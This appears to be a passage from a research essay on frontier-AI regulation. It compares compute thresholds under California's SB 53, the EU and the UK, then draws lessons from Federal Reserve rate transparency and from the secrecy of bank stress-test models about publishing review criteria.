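In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer showed that the 10^26 threshold was badly out of date. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had typically overestimated the totals. A post on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), adds that according to a clarification on Twitter, Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning. The law also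 counts reinforcement learning toward the threshold.

So does SB 53 still cover Anthropic? A company becomes a frontier developer once it has trained, or started to train, a single model above the line. Kaplan wrote "most" and not "all". Vladimir Nesov, who commented on the LessWrong post, guessed that Mythos and Fable had used more than 10^26 operations. If that is right, Anthropic is covered, but many of the law's duties apply only to the models above the line:

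- The published framework has to cover only those models.
- The company owes a transparency report only when it releases one of them, or a substantially modified version.
- It must report critical safety incidents involving them. For its other models, the law merely encourages reports.
- Whistleblower protection reaches further. Employees responsible for safety can report a catastrophic risk from any of the company's general-purpose models.

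Anthropic could therefore release a model more capable than any existing one, and California would not require a safety report on it if it was trained with slightly fewer than 10^26 operations. Anthropic could still publish one voluntarily. The law would not apply at all to a company that had never started training a model above that threshold, however capable its models were.

There were already signs of the problem in Epoch's estimates, which in May 2026 put only three models above 10^26 training operations: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5, all released in 2025. Mythos, whose hacking ability had just alarmed Washington, was not among them, though Epoch may have had too little information to include it.

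Ordinary progress in training methods is enough to cause this, even if developers do not design around a threshold. Nesov guesses that methods new in 2026 achieve the same result with about a third of the computation. If so, a developer could use 10^26 operations to match a model that previously needed 3 × 10^26. SB 53 would not cover the new model, since the law requires more than 10^26 operations. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it would still cover the model. Two more improvements of the same size would reduce the total to about 1.1 × 10^25, still above the EU's threshold, but a third improvement would bring it below.

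The EU can also adjust more quickly than California. The Commission may change its threshold by a delegated act, a kind of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object, and it can designate a model without changing the threshold. California's Department of Technology can only recommend a new definition, which the legislature has to pass a law to adopt. Its first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, and then every year. CSIS describes an earlier draft of SB 53 that would have had the attorney general report to the legislature if smaller developers became dangerous, but that provision was dropped. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he warned that smaller models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill covered.

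SB 53 lists what the department should look for in a better definition, and much of the list concerns predictability. Companies should be able to work out before training whether the law will cover them, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the result. The first two criteria favour counting operations, because a company plans its computation in advance and learns what the model can do only later. Outside verification is a weaker argument for counting operations than it used to be, now that Kaplan has shown how far off the outside estimates were.

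The department could recommend a lower number, such as the EU's 10^25. That would cover roughly fifteen more models by Epoch's count, although some of those estimates may also be too high. Or it could measure capability more directly. Kaplan was responding to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies set voluntary limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. A legal threshold based on loss would adjust automatically as training methods improved. But it would not reflect the abilities that reinforcement learning adds, and a company could not be sure of its score until it had paid for most of the training.

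### Britain has testers but no criteria

Britain has one of the best-known government testing bodies but no law on frontier models. Its AI Security Institute, which attacked Fable 5's safeguards before launch, works with companies that volunteer. *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the British system. The first is "Missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds", and others include the lack of any legal power to get access to models or to stop a release.

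The committee disagrees with the European and Californian approach about who should decide which risks society accepts. It holds that the government must ultimately decide, accountable to Parliament and informed by research. That would take the choice of thresholds away from companies, which have a commercial interest in setting them generously. But the government would then have to write the criteria that the EU and California have so far avoided writing, on a subject where companies know more than officials do.

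If Parliament gave officials the power to stop a release before anyone had defined an acceptable risk, British developers would be about as uncertain as American ones were in June. The committee also wants developers to have a legal duty to prevent harm. That duty would be a very broad standard without a definition of the harm and of how much risk is too much.

The government had not moved much closer to thresholds by the end of November. In September the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told the committee that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On November 30 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave MPs four principles: human control at every level, transparency, independent verification and AI for good, according to a transcript published by Liam Byrne, the committee's chair (*Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). Burnham spoke of developers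 being transparent with governments and the public, but did not mention what governments should tell developers.

| Authority | Who writes the criteria | Who sees them | What a breach can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Lawmakers and the Commission decide which models are covered; the developer sets acceptable risk, subject to the AI Office's judgement | Anyone can read the Act, guidelines and Code; the AI Office gets the developer's full framework, and the public may get a summary | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or recall of the model |
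| California | The legislature defines coverage and catastrophic harm; the developer sets acceptable risk | Everyone, except for redacted parts | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York | As in California | As in California | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois | As in California | As in California, plus independent auditors from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
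| United Kingdom | Nobody yet | Nobody | No penalty specific to frontier models |

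## Did the Federal Reserve become easier to predict once it explained its decisions?

No AI regulator has yet made enough rulings for anyone to measure whether publishing its criteria helps outsiders forecast them, but the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, has made enough decisions to study. Its Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) normally meets eight times a year to set a target for the federal funds rate, the interest rate banks charge each other for overnight loans. Traders have been able to bet directly on that rate since 1988, and since then the Fed has gone from hiding its decisions to explaining them at length. Forecasts improved as the Fed became more open, mainly those looking a few months ahead, but it is harder to determine how much the explanations contributed.

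### Guessing from the trading desk

Before 1994 the FOMC did not announce changes in its interest rate target. It sent instructions to the Fed's trading desk in New York, which moved the rate by buying or selling government securities, usually the next morning. According to *Central Bank Communication and Monetary Policy* (Blinder, Ehrmann and colleagues, 2008), traders inferred the target from the type and size of these operations. The committee published its decision only after the following meeting, when it might already be out of date, so outsiders had to work out the current target as well as predict the next one.

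Traders sometimes guessed wrong. In October 1989, the Fed's trading desk left extra money in the banking system during stock market turmoil, and traders concluded that the Fed had cut its rate, though the cut came two days later. In November 1990, Swanson notes, a volatile market obscured a quarter-point cut, and the Wall Street Journal's credit column identified it two days later than usual.

Fed chairs defended the secrecy on practical grounds. Paul Volcker argued in 1984 that outsiders would read an immediate announcement as a commitment, making it harder for the Fed to change course. Alan Greenspan told Congress in 1989 that a duty to announce "could impede timely and appropriate adjustments to policy". Less than five years later, he began announcing decisions voluntarily. Blinder and colleagues find the old objections quaint, because telling people what a committee has decided doesn't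 bind it afterwards.

The first announcement, on February 4, 1994, was of the first rate increase in five years. Announcing decisions promptly had not yet made them predictable, so the increase surprised investors, and the Dow Jones share index fell 2.4% that day (Rugaber, in *Warsh's gamble*, 2026).

### What the Fed began to publish

The Fed became more transparent in small steps. The list below gives those steps up to 2007, based on Swanson, Blinder and colleagues, and Sellon's *Monetary Policy Transparency and Private Sector Forecasts* (2008).

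| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 1992–2000 | The FOMC gradually moved its decisions to scheduled meetings |
| March 1993 | It began publishing minutes, six to eight weeks after each meeting |
| February 1994 | It began announcing rate changes at once, with a brief reason |
| August 1994 | It added a description of the economy and fuller reasons |
| May 1999 | It began issuing a statement even when the rate stayed the same, with a hint about the likely direction of the next move |
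| Early 2000 | It replaced the hint with a "balance of risks" between weak growth and inflation |
| March 2002 | It began naming who had voted which way, and what dissenters wanted |
| 2003–2006 | It gave unusually explicit guidance on future rates |
| February 2005 | It began releasing the minutes before the next meeting |
| November 2007 | It began publishing its members' economic forecasts four times a year, looking three years ahead |
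| January 2012 | It set an inflation target of 2% and began publishing each official's projection of the rate, without names |

The rate projections appear as dots on a chart, so reporters call them the "dots".

The Fed has never published its decision function. Economists approximate it with a formula, the Taylor rule:

rate = neutral rate + g × (output gap) + h × (inflation gap)

The neutral rate is the interest rate that suits an economy in balance. The gaps measure how far output is from its sustainable level and inflation from its target, and h is the number of points the Fed adds to its rate for each point of excess inflation. If the neutral rate is 4%, output is normal, inflation is one point too high and h is 1.5, the Fed would set 5.5%. An outsider who thought h was 1 would forecast 5% and miss by 50 basis points (half a percentage point), even with a perfect forecast of inflation.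 By explaining its decisions at each meeting, the Fed could in principle help outsiders correct their estimate of h.

No central bank follows such a formula strictly. Ben Bernanke, who later became Fed chair, argued in 2004 that a complete rule is impractical because policy might have to respond to an effectively infinite number of contingencies. Outsiders have to learn how a central bank sets policy from its decisions, the reasons it gives, and its officials' speeches.

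Besides accountability, the Fed has a practical reason to be predictable. Few people borrow overnight, but mortgage rates and company bond yields depend on where investors expect the overnight rate to go over several years, so the Fed influences the economy more when investors foresee that path correctly. Mervyn King, who later ran the Bank of England, said a central bank should be "boring", so that only the economy makes news.

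### Reading a forecast from a futures price

To measure predictability, researchers need to know what outsiders expected before each decision. They can estimate this from the price of federal funds futures, which are bets on the average federal funds rate over a calendar month. The price is 100 minus the average that traders expect.

Suppose the rate is 4.00%, the FOMC meets in the middle of the month and the contract trades at 96.10. The price implies an average rate of 3.90% for the month. The rate is 4.00% for the first half, so it must average 3.80% for the second. Traders therefore expect the rate to fall by 20 basis points. If the only possible outcomes are a quarter-point cut and no change, the chance of a cut is 20/25, or 80%. The exchange operator CME publishes such probabilities in its FedWatch tool, and news reports quote them before every meeting.

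Estimating the odds of a rate change from futures prices requires an assumption about which outcomes are possible. A price that fits an 80% chance of a quarter-point cut and a 20% chance of no change also fits a 40% chance of a half-point cut and a 60% chance of no change. The estimate is also less reliable for meetings late in the month. If only five days of a 30-day month remain after the meeting, an error of one basis point in the monthly average becomes an error of six in the expected rate, which is why Swanson uses the next month's contract for meetings in the last six days. Futures prices also include a risk premium, especially for distant months, as Middeldorp (2011) points out in *Central Bank Transparency, the Accuracy of Professional Forecasts, and Interest Rate Volatility*.

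A good forecast can still have a substantial error. In the example, the expected rate of 3.80% is five basis points off if the Fed cuts to 3.75% and 20 off if it does nothing. Even if the 80% probability of a cut was correct, the average error would be eight basis points. Futures errors are close to zero only when traders are nearly certain of the outcome and turn out to be right.

### Smaller errors after 1994

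Swanson compared futures prices with the rates that followed, from late 1988 to the end of 2003. Before February 1994, the average error was 11 basis points for forecasts one month ahead, 33 for three months and 62 for five. From then until the end of 2000, the errors were about 6, 14 and 26 basis points. Traders also became more certain in advance, judging by the price of options on interest rates, and professional forecasters disagreed less.

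The Fed could not have improved forecasts three and five months ahead by leaking its decisions to the press a few days early, as some people had suggested it was doing.

The improvement partly reversed in 2001. On January 3 the Fed began a long series of large cuts, and forecasts for the following two years were much worse. When Swanson includes the years up to 2003, the average errors after February 1994 are about 6 basis points one month ahead, 17 at three months and 34 at five. These are still well below the early figures, but traders may have done better in the 1990s only because the rate was moving less.

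To check this, Swanson measured how far the rate had moved in the 90 days before each meeting. A move of one percentage point added about eight basis points to the one-month error, and large recent moves explained much of the deterioration in 2001. After he allowed for these moves and for uncertainty about the economy, errors still fell over time, though about a third less steeply than the uncorrected errors up to 2000. Swanson points out that if a central bank were perfectly transparent, its recent moves should not make the next one harder to predict. The Fed's recent moves did, which suggests that outsiders still did not know how gradually it liked to act.

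Forecasts of the Fed's decisions could also have improved because forecasters understood the economy better, rather than how the Fed responds to it. Swanson compared forecasts of interest rates with forecasts of output and inflation from the same survey of professionals. Between 1991 and 2000, the error in forecasting a short-term interest rate one quarter ahead started at about 56 basis points and shrank by about four a year. Errors for economic growth did not shrink, and the small decline for inflation was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Forecasters had apparently improved at predicting the Fed without improving at predicting the economy. This is the strongest evidence in the paper, although the Fed also considers factors other than growth and inflation, and forecasters may have become better at predicting some of those.

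Lange, Sack and Whitesell, whose results Sellon reports, found that the share of a rate change that surprised traders fell from nearly 60% in 1989–1993 to 24% in 1994–2000. Swanson's measure of surprise on announcement days barely fell, averaging 5.6 basis points before 1994 and about 5.5 afterwards if the years to 2003 are included. The measures aren't equivalent, since Swanson's also counts meetings at which the Fed surprised traders by doing nothing, and his period includes the big cuts of 2001. Still, his best evidence concerns forecasts made months ahead, and his evidence about announcement days is weak.

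### Did the explanations do it?

To test whether traders had learned how the Fed makes decisions just by watching it for longer, Swanson measured how much FOMC meetings reduced uncertainty about interest rates six to nine months ahead. Before 1994, a meeting reduced it by about one basis point on average, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. After 1994, a meeting reduced it by four to five basis points, out of roughly 73. An abrupt change in February 1994 is hard to explain by gradual learning.

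Some of the drop in uncertainty after 1994 may have come from the Fed moving its rate changes into scheduled meetings, because those meetings then usually settled whether the rate would change. Swanson measured uncertainty around scheduled meetings. According to Sellon, the Fed changed its rate 24 times between 1989 and 1992, six times at scheduled meetings and the rest in conference calls. From 1994 to January 2008 it made 55 changes, 49 of them at scheduled meetings.

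The new timetable must also have reduced the surprises themselves. Traders can forecast a decision better when they know its date, even if they learn nothing about how officials decide. Sellon credits the timetable with a large part of the fall from 60% to 24%.

Markets also began to predict the Fed better before any of the reforms. Sellon reviews research finding that their predictions were considerably better in the late 1980s and early 1990s than in the early 1980s. The Fed may simply have begun to behave more regularly. Swanson concedes that most of the gain in the 1990s was gradual and did not start with the first announcement.

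The next table compares two sets of errors, in basis points, over a longer period. Kwan's come from futures prices and Sellon's from a survey of professional forecasters.

| Forecast | Before 1994 | From 1994 to 2002 or 2003 | 2003–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwan, one month ahead | 15 | 7 | 2 |
| Kwan, six months ahead | 80 | 48 | 21 |
| Sellon, one quarter ahead | 27 | 23 | 7 |
| Sellon, two quarters ahead | 60 | 58 | 24 |
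| Sellon, one year ahead | 114 | 122 | 47 |
| Sellon, two years ahead | 207 | 164 | 66 |

Sellon's survey shows no statistically significant break in 1994 at any horizon. After the Federal Reserve had announced and explained its decisions for nine years, forecasts a year ahead were no better than before. These results seem to differ from the futures results because of the early years, when professional forecasters were already more accurate than the newly opened futures market.

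Forecast errors fell sharply from 2003, and by then the Fed was indicating its future decisions as well as explaining past ones. In August 2003 it wrote that it could keep rates low "for a considerable period". By November 2003, forecasters were accurately predicting the path of the rate over the following two years. In May 2004 the Fed began describing the coming rises as likely to be "measured", and it repeated the word at the next 12 meetings.

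But this evidence comes from a period without a serious shock, when the Fed told people roughly what it would do and then did it in small, regular steps. That made it easy to predict even if nobody understood how it would react to a recession. When it next had to cut rates quickly, forecasters did badly again. In November 2007 they expected a rate of 4.2% for the first quarter of 2008, but by the end of January the Fed had cut it to 3%. Sellon found that over two decades forecasters became better at predicting rises, but not much better at predicting cuts, which usually come in response to bad news.

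*Transparency, expectations, and forecasts*, another study of American forecasters, suggests that the statements may have made forecasters agree more without making them much more accurate. After 1994 their forecasts became more alike, but the errors they all shared, which account for most of the total error, hardly shrank.

Results from other countries are also mixed. Middeldorp compared 24 economies between 1998 and 2005, using an index that gives central banks up to 15 points for the types of information they disclose. In 2005, scores ranged from 2 for India to 13.5 for New Zealand. Where transparency rose, forecasts of interest rates three months ahead became more accurate and rates became less volatile, but forecasts a year ahead did not improve significantly. The sample begins during the Asian financial crisis, when forecast errors were very large in several countries that later became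 more open. Middeldorp controls for ratings of economic and financial risk, but the estimated effect of openness may still include some of the recovery from the crisis.

Studies of individual central banks do not all agree either. In Norway, interest rates moved less on announcement days after the central bank began to forecast its own rate, but forecasts of European Central Bank policy grew further apart up to 2005. Clemens Kool and Daniel Thornton found in *How Effective Is Central Bank Forward Guidance?* (2015) that publishing a future path for the rate helped forecasters in Norway and Sweden, but only over short horizons. They found little benefit in New Zealand, which had published one the longest.

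The quality of a central bank's explanations may matter more than the quantity. Fracasso, Genberg and Wyplosz graded the inflation reports of 19 central banks and found that banks with more convincing and better-written reports surprised markets less. This may be because competent central banks both write well and behave predictably.

### The eve of a meeting and the year before it

The Federal Reserve's decisions are much easier to forecast the day before a meeting, when the latest inflation and employment figures are out and officials have usually given several speeches, than a year earlier. Recent forecasts made the day before have also been more accurate than those made a year ahead.

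Some of the best recent evidence comes from Kalshi, a regulated American exchange where people bet on events. Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026) describe its interest rate contracts in *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, a Federal Reserve working paper. Each contract pays one dollar if the top of the Fed's target range is above a certain level after a given meeting. In July 2025, the contract for above 4.00% after the December meeting cost 40 cents, and the contract for above 4.25% cost 22 cents. The difference implies an 18% chance that the top of the range would be 4.25%. Because there is a contract for every level, the prices give a probability for each outcome, whereas FedWatch must derive its probabilities from a single average.

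For the Federal Reserve's September 2025 meeting, futures implied a 75% chance of a quarter-point cut, assuming the only alternative was no change. Prices on Kalshi, a prediction market, implied a lower chance of that cut and spread the rest over several outcomes. For the October meeting, Kalshi bettors gave some probability to seven different outcomes.

On the day before each meeting since 2022, Kalshi's bettors gave the highest odds to the outcome the Fed went on to choose, a significantly better record than that of futures. The comparison favors Kalshi somewhat, because it uses the most likely outcome for Kalshi but the average outcome for futures. On the eve of the September 2024 meeting, futures implied about a 64% chance of a half-point cut and a 36% chance of a quarter-point cut. The average was a cut of 41 basis points, so the futures forecast missed by nine when the Fed cut by 50.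 A forecaster who picked the likelier outcome from the same odds would have been right. Most economists in surveys had expected a quarter-point cut and missed by 25 basis points.

Kalshi's forecasts had a perfect record on the eve of meetings. About 150 days ahead, or three meetings, they were far less accurate, roughly matching those of the professionals in a New York Fed survey. Most of the remaining uncertainty seems to be about the economy, which is close to what King meant by boring. Diercks and colleagues found that between 2022 and 2025 the range of rates that bettors thought possible narrowed substantially after economic data came out, especially inflation figures.

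Forecasts a year ahead can still fail badly. In December 2021, Fed officials' median projection for the interest rate at the end of 2022 was 0.9%, and traders expected about three quarter-point rises. Inflation then climbed to its highest level in four decades, and the Fed ended 2022 with a target range of 4.25% to 4.50%. The officials presumably understood better than anyone how they made decisions, but they missed by about 3.5 percentage points because they had not foreseen the inflation.

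In May 2022 Jerome Powell, then the Fed chair, told reporters that the committee was not actively considering a rise of three quarters of a point. A bad inflation report came out on June 10, during the quiet period when officials do not discuss policy in public. Press reports then led traders to expect a larger rise, and on June 15 the Fed raised the rate by three quarters of a point. Traders had predicted the decision correctly by the eve of the meeting, but Powell's guidance had misled anyone who had relied on it since May.

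### Can a clear signal make forecasts worse?

In 2002 Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin published the best-known theoretical argument against disclosure. In their model, traders want to estimate some fact about the economy correctly, but they also want to stay close to each other's estimates, as people do when they may have to sell an asset to someone else later. Each trader has a private estimate, x, and all of them see the central bank's public signal, y. Because everyone sees y, it helps a trader guess what the others will do, so each trader gives it more weight than its accuracy deserves:

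estimate = (αy + (1 − r)βx) / (α + (1 − r)β)

Here α is the precision of the public signal and β is the precision of the private estimates, where precision means one divided by the variance of the error. The number r, between 0 and 1, measures how much traders care about matching each other. At r = 0 the formula is the ordinary precision-weighted average. As r rises, traders rely less on their private estimates and more on the public signal, so a mistake by the central bank has a larger effect on all of them.

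The table works this out for private estimates with an average squared error of 1.

| Precision of the public signal compared with private estimates | Average squared error if traders don't care about matching (r = 0) | Average squared error if they care a lot (r = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| No public signal | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One tenth | 0.91 | 1.33 |
| Half | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Four times | 0.20 | 0.22 |

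A poor public signal makes traders who want to match each other a third worse off than silence would. The economist Lars Svensson replied that this is true only if the central bank knows much less than the traders do, which he thinks is very rare. In the last column, the signal does harm only if it is less than half as precise as the traders' private estimates, and for any value of r, a signal at least as precise as those estimates is better than none. Blinder and colleagues add that when the bank talks about its own plans, nobody knows them better than it does.

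Each side may be right about a different kind of disclosure. The Fed's account of how it weighs inflation against unemployment is a very precise signal, because the Fed is describing itself. Its inflation forecast is much less precise. A projection of future interest rates combines the two, and people can easily treat all of it as inside knowledge. The December 2021 projections were a clear public signal that was very wrong, though traders might not have foreseen the inflation even if the Fed had kept quiet.

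Svensson's reply also treats private knowledge as fixed. Demertzis and Hoeberichts let traders pay for better information and found that this strengthens the case against disclosure. Kool, Middeldorp and Rosenkranz showed that good public information can discourage people from collecting their own, which may make the market less accurate. Laboratory experiments by two of them support this. Middeldorp's comparison of 24 economies suggests that the effect was too small to cancel the benefit of openness over three months. The effect could partly explain why there was no clear benefit over twelve.

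Kevin Warsh, who succeeded Powell as Fed chair in 2026, has a related worry that financial markets have come to depend too much on the Fed's guidance. At his first meeting, in June, the FOMC cut its statement to 132 words, from 341 in April, and left out any hint about future moves, Rugaber reported. Warsh submitted no rate projection and launched a review of the Fed's communications (Saphir, *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path 'dot,' launches communications review*, 2026). He also declined to commit to a press conference after every meeting (Cortright, *Warsh Sets Up Five Task Forces*, 2026).

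The yield on two-year government bonds, which follows expectations of Fed policy, rose from 4.05% before the meeting to 4.16% the day after. Investors may have been reacting to the outlook for rates rather than to the missing guidance, so the rise is weak evidence about the effect of withholding guidance. George Pearkes, a strategist at Bespoke Investment Group, expected more volatile markets and mortgage rates perhaps a quarter of a point higher than otherwise.

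The next few months gave an early picture of how markets forecast the Fed with less guidance. In mid-August, betting markets put the chance of a September rate rise at 25% (Duprey, *The Odds for a September Fed Rate Hike Plunged to 25%*, 2026). By September 1 the odds had passed 50%, which South credited to Warsh in *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh Pushed September Rate Hike Odds Past 50%* (2026). On September 11, five days before the meeting, they were above 85%, and Duprey pointed to that morning's inflation figures in *With Just 5 Days to Next FOMC Meeting* (2026). Odds also swung under Powell, and one meeting cannot show whether they now swing more. But even with a shorter statement and no official hints, traders treated the chair's words as news about how the Fed would decide.

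## Why do central banks disclose less when they examine banks?

The Federal Reserve also supervises large banks. For years it explained its interest rate decisions at length but kept much of its method for testing banks secret, until the banks sued. No single trader can shift the economy that interest rates respond to, but a bank controls many of the facts on which examiners judge it. If a bank learns that examiners treat a certain kind of loan as safe, it can buy more of those loans.

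An AI developer is in the same position as a bank under examination, so the record of rate forecasts is of limited use to an AI regulator. The record is fair evidence that people can forecast an institution's decisions somewhat better, a few months ahead, once it explains them, and a developer planning a launch wants that kind of help. But it doesn't show whether developers would game published criteria, because traders had no way to game the Fed's decisions. A supervisor also has less to gain than a rate-setter from being predictable, and sometimes prefers to leave firms in doubt.

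Outsiders could also learn how the Fed sets rates more easily, because anyone can look up the inflation and employment figures behind each decision. Most of the facts in a review of an AI model are private, so a developer that reads about a ruling on a rival's model cannot easily tell how similar its own case is.

### Keeping banks unsure of a rescue

Central banks can lend to a bank that has run out of cash, but many have avoided saying in advance which banks they would rescue. Central bankers call this constructive ambiguity. It is meant to limit moral hazard, which here means banks taking more risk because they expect a rescue.

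Suppose a bank can make safe loans that earn $4 million for certain, or risky loans that earn $10 million four times in five and lose $40 million one time in five. The risky loans earn nothing on average, so a bank that bears its own losses makes the safe ones. If the bank is sure that the central bank would cover the loss, the risky loans earn it $8 million on average, so it makes those instead. If it thinks a rescue has probability q, they earn it 8q million on average, which is more than the safe loans earn only when q is above one half. The central bank can therefore restrain the bank without ruling out a rescue, as long as the bank thinks the probability of one is below one half.

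A central bank could restrain banks even more by announcing that it will never rescue anyone, but few people would believe it, because letting a very large bank fail can do enormous damage. Ambiguity also does harm when people guess wrong. In March 2008 the Fed helped JPMorgan Chase buy the failing investment bank Bear Stearns. Many investors seem to have taken that as a precedent, and they panicked when Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September.

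Constructive ambiguity is a poor model for reviewing AI releases. Officials hope never to have to decide on a rescue, and banks can run their ordinary business without knowing whether they would get one, but an AI developer needs a ruling for every major launch.

### What banks could see of the stress test

The annual stress test is much closer to an AI review. The Fed ran the first one in 2009, when investors did not trust banks' own accounts of their losses. It tested 19 institutions, published the results for each, and told ten of them to raise a total of $75 billion. Michael Barr, who worked at the Treasury during the crisis and later became the Fed's vice chair for supervision, recalls in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025) that nine of the ten raised the money privately within six months.

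In the current test, the Fed first writes a scenario for an imaginary severe recession in which, for example, unemployment peaks at 10% or more. It then uses its own statistical models to estimate what each bank would earn and lose in that recession, given the loans and securities the bank holds. Finally, it uses the estimate to set a capital requirement. Capital is mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Regulators measure it as a percentage of the bank's assets, counting riskier assets more heavily.

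Since 2020, each bank has had its own stress capital buffer:

buffer = starting capital ratio − lowest ratio in the scenario + four quarters of planned dividends

If a bank's capital ratio starts at 12.0% and falls to 9.1% in the scenario, and the bank plans dividends worth 0.6%, its buffer is 3.5%, which it must hold on top of a basic minimum of 4.5%. If the Fed's models had projected losses one percentage point smaller, the buffer would have been 2.5%, the lowest the rules allow. A bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets would then need $10 billion less capital, so it has good reason to care how the models work.

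The next table shows what the Fed disclosed about each step before the reform. Its sources are the staff memo to the Fed's board *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (Aiken, Williams and colleagues, 2025) and Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020).

| Part of the test | What the Fed published | What it kept back |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | The paths of all 28 variables, every year before the test | Most of its method for choosing them, apart from guides for unemployment and house prices |
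| Loss models | A broad description; from 2019, also some equations, key variables and results for invented loan portfolios | The full equations and their coefficients |
| Capital requirement | The whole formula | Nothing |
| Results | Each bank's projected losses | Some of the detail, even from the bank concerned |

A bank therefore knew the details of the hypothetical recession, its own balance sheet and the formula for the buffer, but could not calculate how much the Fed would expect it to lose. Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, defended this in 2016: "Full disclosure would permit firms to game the system." Banks would take on more of the risks that the models missed and still show small losses in the test.

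The Fed protected its stress tests through timing as well as secrecy. It tested each bank's balance sheet as of December 31 and finished the scenario by mid-February, so no bank could rearrange its holdings after seeing that year's hypothetical recession.

### Too bold or too cautious

Leitner and Williams (2020), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, worked out when the benefits of this kind of secrecy outweigh the harms. In their theory, a bank chooses between a safe asset, which always passes the test, and a risky one. The bank knows what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis. The regulator has only a noisy estimate from its own model and passes the bank if the estimate reaches a set threshold. The bank wants the risky asset whatever its value, since other people bear part of the damage from a collapse. Society benefits only if the asset would hold enough of its value in a crisis.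 A bank that fails has to give up the asset and suffers a further loss, such as a fall in its share price.

Call the bank's gain from the asset u, the cost of failing c and the chance of passing p. The bank buys the asset if

p × u ≥ (1 − p) × c

If the regulator reveals its estimate of an asset, the bank knows whether the asset will pass. The bank then buys anything that will pass, including assets it knows are worse than the regulator thinks. If the regulator keeps the estimate secret, the bank has to rely on its own knowledge, because a bad asset will probably get a low estimate. Fear of failing then keeps the bank away from bad assets, but too much fear will also keep it away from good ones.

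The figures below come from a slightly simplified version of the paper's numerical example. The asset's crisis value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and society gains from it only if that value is above 0.5. The chance of passing rises steadily from 25% for the worst asset to 75% for the best. The last two columns compare society's benefit with what society would get if the bank bought exactly the assets above 0.5 and still had to pass the test.

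| Cost of failing, as a multiple of the gain | What the bank buys if the model is secret | Benefit if the model is secret | Benefit if the bank knows the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Assets above 0.17 | 74% | 50% |
| 1 | Assets above 0.50 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | Assets above 0.83 | 59% | 50% |
| 2.5 | Assets above 0.93 | 29% | 50% |
| More than 3 | Nothing | 0% | 50% |

Secrecy works best when a bank is moderately afraid of failing, and worst when it is very afraid. But Leitner and Williams prove that a regulator free to choose its pass mark always does better with complete secrecy than with complete disclosure, because it can make the test easier if banks are too afraid. In the example, if the regulator lowered the mark from 0.5 to 0.25, a bank whose cost of failing is three times its gain would buy exactly the assets above 0.5.

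This remedy can fail when one pass mark has to suit very different banks. Suppose half of them don't care about failing and the other half dread it. Under secrecy, the first half buy every risky asset and the second half buy none. Whatever the pass mark, society then gets half the benefit it would get from disclosure, so in this case the regulator should publish.

A regulator can also disclose part of what it knows, for instance by telling banks only when its model rates an asset very highly. Banks then treat silence as a mild warning and become more careful, but after a favourable message they buy the asset even if they know it is bad. The *Journal of Finance* version of *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) lists two cases in which some disclosure may help, namely when banks have a large appetite for risk and when capital shortfalls do not do much harm.

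Developers of frontier models probably resemble the mixed group of banks. A failed review might only inconvenience a company with many other businesses but ruin one that had spent everything on a single model, and a regulator would presumably hold both to the same threshold. In the theory, a bank can choose whether to hold the risky asset but can't make it safer, whereas a developer that learns the criteria might improve its safeguards. Supporters of publication count on such improvements, so the theory may understate the case for disclosure in AI.

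### What banks learned anyway

Stress test results became fairly easy to forecast even though the models were secret. Glasserman and Tangirala (2015), in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, compared the projected loan losses of the 18 banks that took part in every test from 2012 to 2014. On a logarithmic scale, losses by bank and type of loan in 2013 and 2014 had a correlation of 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect match.

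Part of that reflects size, since a giant bank loses more dollars than a small one in any recession. Loss rates, or losses as a share of loans, are a harder test of predictability. Their correlation between the two years was 0.98 for credit cards but only 0.41 for second mortgages. Every category was more predictable than it had been between 2012 and 2013.

Glasserman and Tangirala also compared two scenarios from the 2014 test. Each had 28 variables over nine quarters, or 252 numbers, enough to describe two very different recessions. Yet a bank's losses in one scenario were almost a fixed multiple of its losses in the other. Bank of America's losses were a little over 25% higher in the harsher scenario across all seven types of loan. When the Fed announced the 2014 results, bank share prices did not respond significantly to the projected losses, probably because investors had expected them.

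To game the test, a bank has to know how its projected losses would change if it swapped one kind of loan for another. It can predict its next result without knowing this, because if its portfolio barely changes, it can guess that the result will barely change either. The published loss rates showed roughly how harshly the Fed treated each broad category of loan, but not which loans within a category carried risks that the models underestimated.

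Some banks gamed the test without that knowledge. In the late 2010s, according to Barr's speech, they bought "macro hedges", short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the Fed's scenarios. The hedges were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. But banks had to renew them constantly, and the price would have become prohibitive as a real downturn approached. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice.

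Barr, who opposes disclosure, tells this story as a warning, and he does not name the banks or give figures for each. It is still good evidence that banks will game a test when they can, but weaker evidence for keeping models secret, because the models were already secret. The banks only had to expect that the next year's scenario would again be a deep recession.

### The lawsuit and the 2025 proposals

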